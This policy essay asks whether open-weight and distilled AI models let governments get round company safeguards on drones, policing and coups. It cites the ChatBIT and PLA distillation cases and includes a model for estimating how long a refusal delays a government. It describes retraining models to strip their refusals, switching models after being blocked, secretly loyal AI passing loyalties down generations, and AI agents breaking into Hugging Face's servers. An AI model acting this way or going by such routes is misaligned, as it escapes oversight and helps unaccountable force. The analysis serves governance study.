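# Open-weight and distilled AI models as a way around safeguards on automated force

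## Automated force, model safeguards and the fallback problem

Automated force is the use of weapons, drones, robots and policing systems that select, track or act against people with few or no human operators. Some of the software for these systems now comes from private companies that sell access to general-purpose AI models, and some of these companies limit how governments may use the models. A company may train its model to refuse certain requests, monitor how each account uses it, or forbid customers to direct weapons with it.

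A government that runs into such a limit can turn to other models. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters (weights) for anyone to download, run and alter. Engineers can also train a replacement on the restricted model's outputs (distillation). The fallback problem is the question of how much a company's safeguards achieve while these alternatives exist. Some analysts hold that open and distilled models make the safeguards useless. Others answer that the safeguards still cause delays and raise costs, because a substitute is weaker, hard to run or slow to get into service. Still others see open models as a protection in themselves, because they keep any one government or company from being the only holder of the strongest AI. Most public evidence concerns the United States and China, and may not apply well to, say, a mid-sized state that buys its drones abroad.

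### Rulers and the people who can refuse

A ruler who wants to use force against a population has always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can stall, leak or refuse. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how this works in military coups. According to Singh, nobody in an army wants a bloodbath and everybody wants to end up on the winning side, so the plotter's main task is to convince each unit that the others have already joined the coup. This is why plotters have traditionally seized the radio station first. Davidson argues that a tenth of the army can be enough if the rest stay put because they cannot tell what their comrades think.

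The same dependence can bring down a regime. Davidson recalls that a military government in Ghana handed back power after widespread discontent, because soldiers belong to the society they govern and the country could not function without everyone else's cooperation. He also thinks a US president who asked the armed forces to help overturn the constitutional order would get very little help, because personnel are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

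Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is an imperfect check. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and many armies have fired on crowds when ordered to. But the possibility of refusal forces a ruler to keep a coalition together and to find justifications that its members can repeat in public.

Automation shrinks the coalition of people needed to use force, but it has not eliminated it. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, a person still picks the target for the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone in use in Ukraine, and the drone then completes the attack by itself, including the final strike. No weapon yet seems able to find, rank and pursue many kinds of target over a long period without people. Still, the trend towards automation is clear enough. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian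 casualties in the war in Ukraine, and on 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

A remotely piloted drone still has a pilot who can refuse an order, but software may replace the people who support the pilot sooner. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should now count as a weapon system itself, alongside the drone that carries the explosive. *Losing the Loop*, from the US military's Institute for National Strategic Studies, describes how, as such software improves, the human role moves away from the moment of action and into design, programming and authorization. A strike that once needed the cooperation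 of analysts, staff officers and a crew may come to need only a programmer and one official who approves the system in advance. The number of people able to refuse can therefore fall a long way before any machine replaces an infantryman.

### The Forethought report

Much of the later argument about automated force starts from *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in April 2025. The paper argues that AI systems better than top human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking would let one person or a very small group seize a state, including an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors.

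The risk closest to automated force is *singular loyalty*, in which a leader fills the army or the civil service with AI systems that openly obey him. This need not look like a plot. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that military robots follow his orders sounds like ordinary civilian control. Davidson suggests in the interview that it might be entirely legal under current US law. The authors also stress that the alternative is hard to write, because someone has to specify what a robot should do when an order conflicts with the law, or when two branches of government disagree about what the law is. In a crisis, nobody may bother to do this.

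*Secret loyalty* is the risk that an AI system appears to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until it reached military systems. Current techniques for doing this are reportedly crude and easy to discover.

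*Exclusive access* means a few people have AI far stronger than anyone else's. They could design weapons without a workforce that might blow the whistle, break into military systems others have deployed, or out-plan their opponents.

These are forecasts. Forethought acknowledges that all three factors depend on AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and that experts disagree about when or whether it will arrive, though it considers five to ten years plausible. The fallback problem affects the factors in different ways. If strong models circulate freely, exclusive access becomes harder to keep, but singular loyalty becomes easier to arrange, because a leader who holds a model's weights can have it trained to obey him without asking any company. Several of Forethought's proposed remedies, such as terms of service, trained refusals, and tight security around models without guardrails,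 assume that the developer keeps control of its model.

### What a company can restrict, and what outlives release

A closed model runs only on the computers of its developer or of a host the developer has licensed. Customers send it text or images and receive answers, but they never hold the model itself. An open-weight model is a set of files containing the model's numerical weights. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without an outside connection and change its behavior by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning). In distillation, engineers collect a strong model's answers to many questions and train a second model, the student, to produce similar ones. They can do this with a closed model because they don't need to see its weights.

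Companies restrict closed models in three ways, which public argument tends to run together.

Contract terms are the plainest safeguard. In its March 2026 statement on its deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions of the "social credit" kind. The contract language published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* is looser. It allows use "for all lawful purposes" consistent with law and established safety protocols, so how much it restricts the customer depends on how the customer interprets the law.

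Trained refusals are part of the model itself. Their best-known source is Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), one of its absolute prohibitions is helping any individual or group to seize illegitimate and extreme societal, military or economic control. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, discusses another passage, which compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" and extends the refusal to requests from Anthropic. The company is deliberately trying to restore in software the check that armies lose through automation, but publishing this aim does not show that Claude would refuse in practice.

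Control of hosted access is the remaining layer, and technically the strongest. OpenAI says that the Pentagon will reach its models only through the cloud, that OpenAI will run the safety software, including classifiers (smaller models that screen use), and that it will not put its models on edge devices, the small computers carried on drones and vehicles. A host can monitor, slow or cut off use, but it can also miss a great deal. Transformer relays an objection, which The Verge took from a source familiar with the negotiations, that a classifier could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a target before the strike. The Atlantic reported that Anthropic also disputes that cloud-only access is reassuring, because drones can use cloud models through networks. The Verge, citing its own source, added that most of the decisions leading up to a strike involve algorithms that run in the cloud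 first. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 of June 2026, meanwhile, calls for contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026).

Once the weights leave the developer, whether by publication, theft or delivery to a customer's own machines, the layers fare very differently:

- Hosted control vanishes. No account remains to close and no log to read.
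- Contract terms can persist as a licence, but only a court or the user's own scruples will enforce it, and neither is much of an obstacle to a government acting on its own territory.
- Trained refusals travel with the weights, which makes them the one layer that technically survives. They last until somebody trains them out. Forethought's authors worry about exactly this inside the companies, where staff fine-tune models routinely and could strip the guardrails by accident or on purpose.

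A distilled student, by contrast, is a new model. It learns the teacher's refusals only if the engineers leave them in the training examples, which they have no reason to do.

### Does any model require several people's approval?

An authorization safeguard is a rule or mechanism that stops a system from using or supporting force unless designated people approve. Forethought proposes a strong version in which large groups of autonomous weapons would act only on orders approved by several officials, possibly with a court that could veto unlawful orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more signatures. The same report's alternative is to leave small groups of weapons under separate junior officers, so that a general could command them all only through subordinates who might refuse.

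No fielded frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its date, is publicly known to work this way, and official US policy takes a different approach. The governing rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that nobody has clearly defined. Senior officials review a weapon before the military develops and fields it, so they approve a type of weapon rather than each strike. A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places responsibility for lawful use with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

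Congress has considered firmer rules. The defence bill that a Senate committee finished marking up on 10 June 2026 would require human supervision, a means of intervention or termination, manual control as a fail-safe, and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The provisions described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) include no rule that several people approve each use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) urges a statutory minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, which is not quite the same as such a rule, and argues for it on grounds of military effectiveness rather than as a guard against coups. In policing, MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the US Department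 of Homeland Security still bars arrests based solely on AI output, but that its revised directive lets one official, the chief AI officer, waive even outright prohibitions where law and governmentwide policy permit.

Provider restrictions are therefore the nearest real case, though an imperfect match, because they prohibit kinds of use rather than requiring a set number of approvals. The reasons behind them also differ. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models are too unreliable, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. A restriction based on that concern would lapse as models improve, just when the Forethought scenarios start to become feasible.

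### The fallback argument

Suppose a company refuses to let a government use its model for some task of automated force. The case that the refusal changes little in the end has five premises:

1. **A substitute exists.** The government can get an open-weight model, distil one, or find another supplier.
2. **It is good enough.** The substitute does the task in question to a standard the government will accept.
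3. **The government can run it.** It has the chips, power and staff, in a data centre or on the weapon.
4. **The government can field it.** It can integrate, test and deploy the model in a working weapon, command or policing system.
5. **Nobody outside can stop it.** No company, court, foreign state or export rule can block one of the earlier steps.

If all five hold, the refusal costs the government some time and money and does not prevent the use.

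These conditions must all hold for the same model, the same task and the same government. Many loose arguments show only that a substitute exists and then jump to the conclusion. In *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, an American military author describes running dozens of AI agents in his basement on six graphics cards and a stack of Mac minis, and he wants the Pentagon to stop assuming that closed frontier models are the only edge. His set-up is decent evidence that a determined amateur can run capable open software, but he calls it a hobby, and it does not test whether those agents could pick out a target or keep working under jamming.

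What counts as "good enough" also depends on the job. According to Transformer, drones like those used in Ukraine often split the work between a vision model, which runs on a Raspberry Pi (a very cheap small computer) and judges whether an object is a target, and a cloud service that does the rest. A refusal by a frontier company hardly affects the vision model. If it has any effect, it is on the planning and data work upstream, so the same argument could hold for one part of a weapon system and fail for the other.

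The effect of a delay also depends on how soon the force is needed. A model that police can field in two years is no use to a ruler who wants to clear a square this month, but an army preparing for a war a decade away may barely notice the delay. Much of the disagreement between the "useless" and "buys time" views arises because writers have different cases in mind.

The argument is also limited to restrictions set by a company. A law requiring three officers to approve a strike would apply whichever model the army used, so replacing Claude with an open model would not get around it. The ruler would have to break or repeal the law, and he would still need people to do that.

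### Three kinds of state

How many of the premises are in doubt depends on who the government is.

States with their own frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China, have the most ways around a refusal. Besides using an open-weight model, they can pressure the company, pay a competitor, or write the procurement rules. The US government has been doing all of this. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), NSPM-11 directs officials to bring in models from multiple vendors and adapt open-source technology for military missions. Small Wars Journal reports that it also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, its next supplier was OpenAI, another closed developer.

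The fallback argument matters most for states with capable engineers but no frontier developer. Such a government has no domestic company to rely on, and a foreign one can cut off its access. A downloadable model changes its position a great deal, provided its engineers can adapt the model and it can get the chips.

States that buy finished systems mostly never handle a model. They buy a drone, a camera network or a command post with the software already inside, and the manufacturer decides whether to use a restricted model or an open one. Provider restrictions and export licences affect these buyers only through that choice. Ukraine, which has skilled drone engineers and also gets the Bumblebee from companies led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, shows that a country can belong to two of these groups at once. For a pure buyer, the switch from a closed model to an open one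 may happen in a supplier's software update, without any decision by the purchasing government.

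## The view that open and distilled models make the safeguards useless

A restriction only constrains people who need what it restricts. People who dismiss provider restrictions start from this point, though most of them are thinking of terrorists and hackers rather than armies and police.

Andrew Dickson makes perhaps the fullest case for this view in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a blog post from February 2026. He was answering an essay in which Amodei proposes defences against dangerous uses of AI, including its use by rulers to control a population. Dickson objects that most of these defences work only if the dangerous user has to come to the company, and that the essay never mentions open models, which give bad actors access "by default".

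He extends the argument to states, writing that China, Russia and other authoritarian governments already run AI surveillance on open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi, and that export controls on chips have not stopped them. He doesn't show which models those governments' systems use, so this part of his case is weaker than the part about how open models work.

Open models also come with "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put it in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), because people can copy the files and pass them on indefinitely. Amodei, whose company sells only closed models, agrees. He wrote in July 2026 that released weights "cannot be withdrawn", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*. Yet in the same post, on Anthropic's site, he says that a ban would not address his most serious national security worries, in part because a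 developer could build the most dangerous systems privately and keep them secret. This makes the fallback argument stronger for a state with its own frontier developers, which doesn't depend on published weights. Lawyers at Mishcon de Reya, commenting on Amodei's post, also doubted that restricting access would keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

One company's caution also achieves little if another company is careless. Özcan and colleagues contrast Anthropic, which warned in 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, with DeepSeek, which let anyone download a model that scored higher than Opus 4 on some general benchmarks. They concede that those benchmarks don't correspond to Anthropic's undisclosed tests. Still, a government that wants help planning raids needs only one developer to publish a capable model.

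At least one user has already switched models in the middle of a job after being refused. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, Claude's guardrails wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face's purpose was defensive, and few organisations are better placed to make that switch, but a well-staffed army or police force could do the same for harmful purposes.

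### What the US government concluded in 2024

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied published weights in 2024. In *Geopolitical Considerations*, its officials accept most of the factual claims behind the "useless" view. They write that American developers cannot tell when or how hostile states use their weights for military research, because anyone can run an open model locally. Such models are also cheap and work where networks are poor, which makes them easier to build into military and intelligence systems. NTIA lists possible uses including target recognition, combat simulation, weapons coordination and drone swarms.

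NTIA also worried that open weights would undercut US chip controls. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips partly to make it harder for rivals to train strong models. A rival that can download a strong American model skips that expense and can spend the money on adapting it. (The rival still needs chips to run the model, a separate question from training it.)

But the officials stopped well short of calling restrictions pointless. They described the extra risk from open models in hostile states' military research as "unknown" and thought it would vary by country. They couldn't say how much the American weights added because they had no measure of what those countries could do with their own models.

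### ChatBIT and the Llama licence

A concrete case came on 1 November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. According to the Reuters story carried by Dawn, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), the researchers' paper had six authors from three institutions, two of which were under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They took a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters, small even then, and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. ChatBIT was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions for commanders. The researchers hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

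Meta's licence prohibited all of this, barring use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", among other things. Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorised". A company spokesperson added that the role of a single, outdated American model was "irrelevant" when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. The prohibition protected little if the model was irrelevant, and Meta had no means of enforcing it if the model mattered.

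Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, read the Chinese papers and called licence terms of this kind "paper tigers" in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024). Besides ChatBIT, he found that engineers at the state aircraft maker AVIC had used Llama 2 to plan the jamming of enemy radar, researchers at the arms maker NORINCO had studied it for simulated combat forces, and police experts had discussed using it to sort incident reports. Özcan and colleagues use the Llama case as their main evidence that legal terms offer little security once a developer has published the weights.

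It is less clear that ChatBIT was any good. Reuters reported that it beat models "roughly 90 per cent as capable" as GPT-4. According to Cheung, the rival was Vicuna-13B, a small model also built on Llama, and the 90% figure was a claim made for Vicuna. The tests, BLEU and ROUGE, mostly score how closely a text's wording matches a reference answer, which is a poor guide to whether an intelligence assessment is right. The Chinese researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called its training data "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used for most large models. Her comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers were adapting a model that had already been through that larger training.

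Within days of the Reuters story, Meta changed its policy to allow more military use. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defence and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir could use Llama. One of his examples was Scale AI, which was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Fortune (2024) called the timing "slightly awkward", though nothing public shows that the ChatBIT story prompted the decision. Meta gave similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. MediaPost's *Meta Makes Its AI Models Available To US Military, Government Allies* describes a later extension to allies in Europe and Asia.

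In August 2026 Meta dropped the old kind of licence for its new open model, Muse Glimmer, and released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In Saini's *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026), Amanda Brock, the head of the industry body OpenUK, describes the new terms as free of "any commercial restrictions". Apache 2.0 doesn't prohibit military use either. So Meta began with a ban it couldn't enforce, then made exceptions for the US government and its allies, and now publishes at least one model with no such ban in its licence.

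According to *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, a 2025 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, global forums on AI governance were still paying little attention to military uses of open models a year after the ChatBIT paper.

### How long trained safeguards last

The refusals trained into a model remain after release, but people who hold the weights can remove them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that on open-weight models such safeguards are "effectively meaningless".

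Researchers have been trying to change this, with modest results so far. One approach, unlearning, trains a model to lose a dangerous skill rather than to decline to use it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), independent testers found that the best tamper-resistant versions hold for only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small update to the weights. That might deter a hobbyist, but a defence laboratory can run many more steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly says that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail under tampering, and lists durability among the central unsolved problems.

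Developers have nonetheless begun to use some of these methods in real releases. OpenAI reported that its open gpt-oss models stayed below its thresholds for high-risk capability even after hostile retraining, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But this test measures capability, so a weak model can pass it without any durable safeguard. According to the same report, it is uncertain how well these methods work against real attackers. Most developers of leading open models publish no tampering tests, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

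A cruder method is for developers to leave the dangerous skill out of the model. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026) that Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models before releasing them. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, thinks that removing material on offensive hacking from the training data balances cost and effect well, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026).

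Removing dangerous knowledge from models would be hard to do for automated force. A developer can try to filter out instructions for attacking a power grid, but a military planner mostly needs the model to read reports, compare images, write code and schedule vehicles. Other users need the same skills. Even perfect unlearning would therefore leave most of the abilities a command system needs.

### Distillation and the company's own outputs

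Even if a company never publishes its model's weights, others can train a substitute on the model's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in 2026 and found that researchers linked to the PLA widely used distillation, in some cases from OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. A group at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training text for a system that monitors social media.

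Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but its account checks didn't prevent this use. That doesn't show how much of the teacher model's ability a student model picks up, though, and a student trained to summarise code hasn't learned to run a campaign.

### Did automated force ever need a frontier model?

Some of the Reuters cases support the more radical claim that automated force never required the most capable models, so restricting them was irrelevant from the start. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video and support targeting after losing contact with its operator. Another group, at the Academy of Military Sciences, ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea. Neither system resembles a general chatbot. Cheung likewise found that PLA experts were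 prioritising lightweight models for the front line.

AVIC's jamming study shows how a language model and smaller software agents may divide the work. Llama 2 chose the broad settings for disrupting enemy radar, while the smaller agents, trained by trial and error, made the rapid adjustments during the fight. In one simulation, adding Llama 2 raised the score for the jamming strategy by roughly 25 to 31 percent. An old, freely available model thus improved a system that already worked without it.

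This version of the argument proves less about safeguards than it seems to, because companies' restrictions apply mainly to the analysis and planning done before a drone is used. A cheap computer's ability to recognise a tank doesn't show that a cheap model can do the work of a roomful of staff officers.

### From "some substitute exists" to "the safeguard does nothing"

Open and distilled models make the safeguards useless only if they do the government's job about as well as the closed model would have, and few people have measured that. Some users with alternatives have chosen the closed model anyway. OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and NTIA took this as a sign that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available. OpenAI concluded instead that if the weights had been public, the same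 hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI couldn't monitor them.

The Chinese researchers' choice of models is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were cheap and well below the best models of their time, so the researchers may have chosen them more for convenience than for quality. If so, a military that lost access to them would use something else.

How much a quality gap matters also depends on whom the government wants to use force against. In an exchange quoted by Dickson, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the AI 2027 scenario, argued that open models will matter little by 2028 because whoever controls far stronger closed models will be able to detect and stop their misuse. He was talking about terrorists with bioweapons, but his point carries over fairly well to a war between two armies, since a weaker planning system may lose to a stronger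 one. A ruler who wants to identify protesters at home, however, has no opposing AI to beat, so a model two years behind the frontier may be good enough unless a foreign power is willing to intervene.

The supply of substitutes isn't guaranteed either. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, released the latest flagship edition without its weights, according to Ding and Anderson. China's commerce ministry has also proposed limits on sending "world-leading" models abroad. If such limits spread, the copies that governments already hold will keep working but become outdated.

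A substitute also needs people to build it. ChatBIT had six named authors at three institutions, and they described their work in a journal that foreigners could read. Six is far fewer than the number of analysts such a tool might one day replace, and nobody has reported that any of the six objected. Still, a government that has to build its own tool needs more such people than one that takes a ready-made service from a company, and any of them could disclose the work.

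Finally, nearly all of this evidence comes from Chinese institutions that American companies had already tried to shut out. They had years to work around the restrictions and few habits to change. Their experience is good evidence of whether a licence or a regional block can stop a determined state from experimenting with American models, but much weaker evidence of how a military would cope if it had built its daily work around a closed model and then lost access.

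## The view that the safeguards still buy time and raise costs

Defenders of provider restrictions on AI models accept that a government refused by a provider will probably find a substitute, but they expect the switch to take time, staff and computers. Their reasoning resembles the case for arms embargoes, which governments keep imposing despite smuggling because smuggled weapons cost more, arrive later and come without the maker's technicians or spare parts.

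Most published versions of the argument are about the rivalry between the United States and China and how long one can stay ahead of the other. The argument needs some adjusting to fit the narrower case of a company refusing to help one government with drones or policing.

### What a refused government has to supply for itself

A customer of a closed model often also gets engineers who work inside its organisation and adapt the product to its needs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen of these "forward deployed engineers" with the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, for offensive cyber operations. A company that refuses a task also withholds its engineers. American forces can hire replacements from contractors like Scale AI, which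 has already adapted an open model for military planning, so for them the loss mostly means spending more, but a smaller state may have nobody to hire.

An AI company that hosts its model also supplies the computers that run it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points out that both training a model and serving it to users take advanced chips. A government that switches to an open model has to find those chips itself, possibly at short notice. The Council on Foreign Relations article also reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, late on a Friday afternoon, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. A foreign army that relied on those models for its planning could have lost the software and the data centre behind it at the same time.

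Testing is a less obvious cost. A developer's published test results describe the model as released. If an army retrains that model to remove its refusals, only the army can test whether the altered version still reads a map or a radar plot correctly.

All this work needs staff, so a provider restriction restores a little of a ruler's old dependence on people who can refuse. The check is weak, though, because the staff are perhaps a few dozen technicians whom the regime can choose for their loyalty, and nobody is ordering them to fire on a crowd.

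### How long is the delay?

For any one government and any one task, the delay that a refusal causes is

**Delay = (date the open model reaches the needed skill + its fielding time) − (date the closed model reached it + its fielding time)**

For the closed model, the fielding time is an estimate of how long integration, testing and deployment would have taken if the company had agreed. The same sum can be rearranged:

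**Delay = capability lag + (open fielding time − closed fielding time)**

Only the difference between the two fielding times counts. The three cases below are hypothetical, with all figures in months.

| Hypothetical case | Capability lag | Closed fielding time | Open fielding time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fielding times | 4 | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| Slower fielding on the open path | 4 | 18 | 24 | 10 |
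| Open models already have the skill | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Suppose a closed model reaches the skill in January, an open-weight or distilled model reaches it in May, and fielding a system takes 18 months with either. With the closed model, the government would have a working system in July of the following year. If the company refuses, the government gets one that November. The refusal delays the system by four months, since the government would have spent the 18 months on fielding anyway. Policymakers could extend the delay by lengthening the lag between the models, for instance by making distillation harder. Four months could still be decisive if a ruler needs the system before a particular election.

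If a system built on an open model takes six months longer to field, engineering accounts for most of the ten-month delay. Policymakers should then give as much attention to the contractors, cloud companies and test facilities that could shorten the work as to the model itself. The six months are also likely to shrink with practice, because engineers who have built one command system around an open model can probably swap in its successor much faster. The capability lag, however, returns each time the frontier moves.

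A company's refusal causes no delay if an open model has the needed skill by the time the government starts work and takes equally long to field. This is true even if a closed model gained the skill a year earlier. The company may still have good reasons of conscience to refuse, but anyone relying on the refusal for protection needs a law on who must approve the use of force instead. The delay can also differ between parts of one weapon system, because open models probably already have the skill for simple target recognition but may not have it for campaign planning.

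The delay can even be negative. An army might put an open model on its own classified network without months of contract negotiations. If open models lag closed ones by four months, and fielding takes 12 months for an open model and 18 for a closed one, the army would finish two months sooner with the open model.

Anthropic's paper says that when a model gains a new ability in autonomous targeting or swarm coordination, the regime that controls the model can field that ability in "weeks, not years". If so, engineering adds only weeks to the delay, which is then little more than the lag. Anthropic mentions that the PLA is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but gives no example of an army fielding a new capability that fast. The claim seems more plausible for updating a system that already runs on AI than for building one. Anthropic also has a stake in the claim,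 since fast fielding strengthens its case for tighter export controls.

A state that is slow to field its AI models can lose its lead over a rival. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China would accept models a year or two behind America's and concentrate on building them into drones, robots and missile targeting, while the better American models stayed in data centres answering questions. Suppose, too, that one country gets a skill first but needs 36 months to field it, while a rival gets it a year later and needs only 18. The first country would finish six months after the rival.

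### Amodei's case for a large lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes the best-known argument for keeping autocracies behind. He mainly proposes that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026, and he took the July attack on Hugging Face as a warning of what more capable agents might do.

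*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the argument that, if China doesn't join a slowdown, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would overtake them. Amodei adds that China could then "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asks governments to keep advanced chips from China, stop smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he again called for "holding the line on export controls" while the United States seeks an agreement with China on safety.

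These measures are meant to lengthen the capability lag in the formula. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six or seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs closely. The estimate relies on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which calculates that the top US labs' roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation wins back about half of it. ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence for the distillation figure is scarce. If that figure is roughly right, stopping all copying would double the lag and add about six months to the delay in any of the cases above where the open model comes from a Chinese lab and doesn't yet have the skill. But nobody expects to stop all copying, and Anthropic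 expects people to find ways around its latest defences.

A national lead restrains the leading country's own government much less, because that government can turn to another domestic company with little or no lag. Amodei's argument therefore supports safeguards against foreign autocracies but barely applies to a president who wants automated force at home.

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop, but he asks what it is supposed to lead in and how that lead would turn into military domination. A higher benchmark score doesn't produce drones, which still require minerals, factories and trained units. He thinks a lead matters when it creates a particular gap, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the other side cannot detect or recover from. He also warns that a very large American lead might convince Beijing that its chance to act is running out. He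 cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which says that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. In that case, the policy meant to buy time would have hastened the conflict.

### How large a lead is enough?

Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, that the United States needed tighter export controls and stronger measures against distillation so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

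She thinks the reason is largely psychological. Benchmarks have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, yet people keep finding other reasons to say China is about to win. They cite its electricity supply, though China lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into useful computing. They also cite researchers returning home, though 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. She argues that if each newly cited Chinese advantage makes the current lead look too small, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to regulate.

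This is a serious problem for Amodei, because his plan involves using the lead to slow down, which is impossible if the lead is always too small. He writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and Anthropic's paper says that prompt action might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Together, these suggest a rough target of one to two years. ChinaTalk adds that slowing down may use up less of the lead than people assume. If Chinese labs gain about six months by learning from American models, and American labs hold each new model back for an extra six months, the Chinese labs have that much less to learn from.

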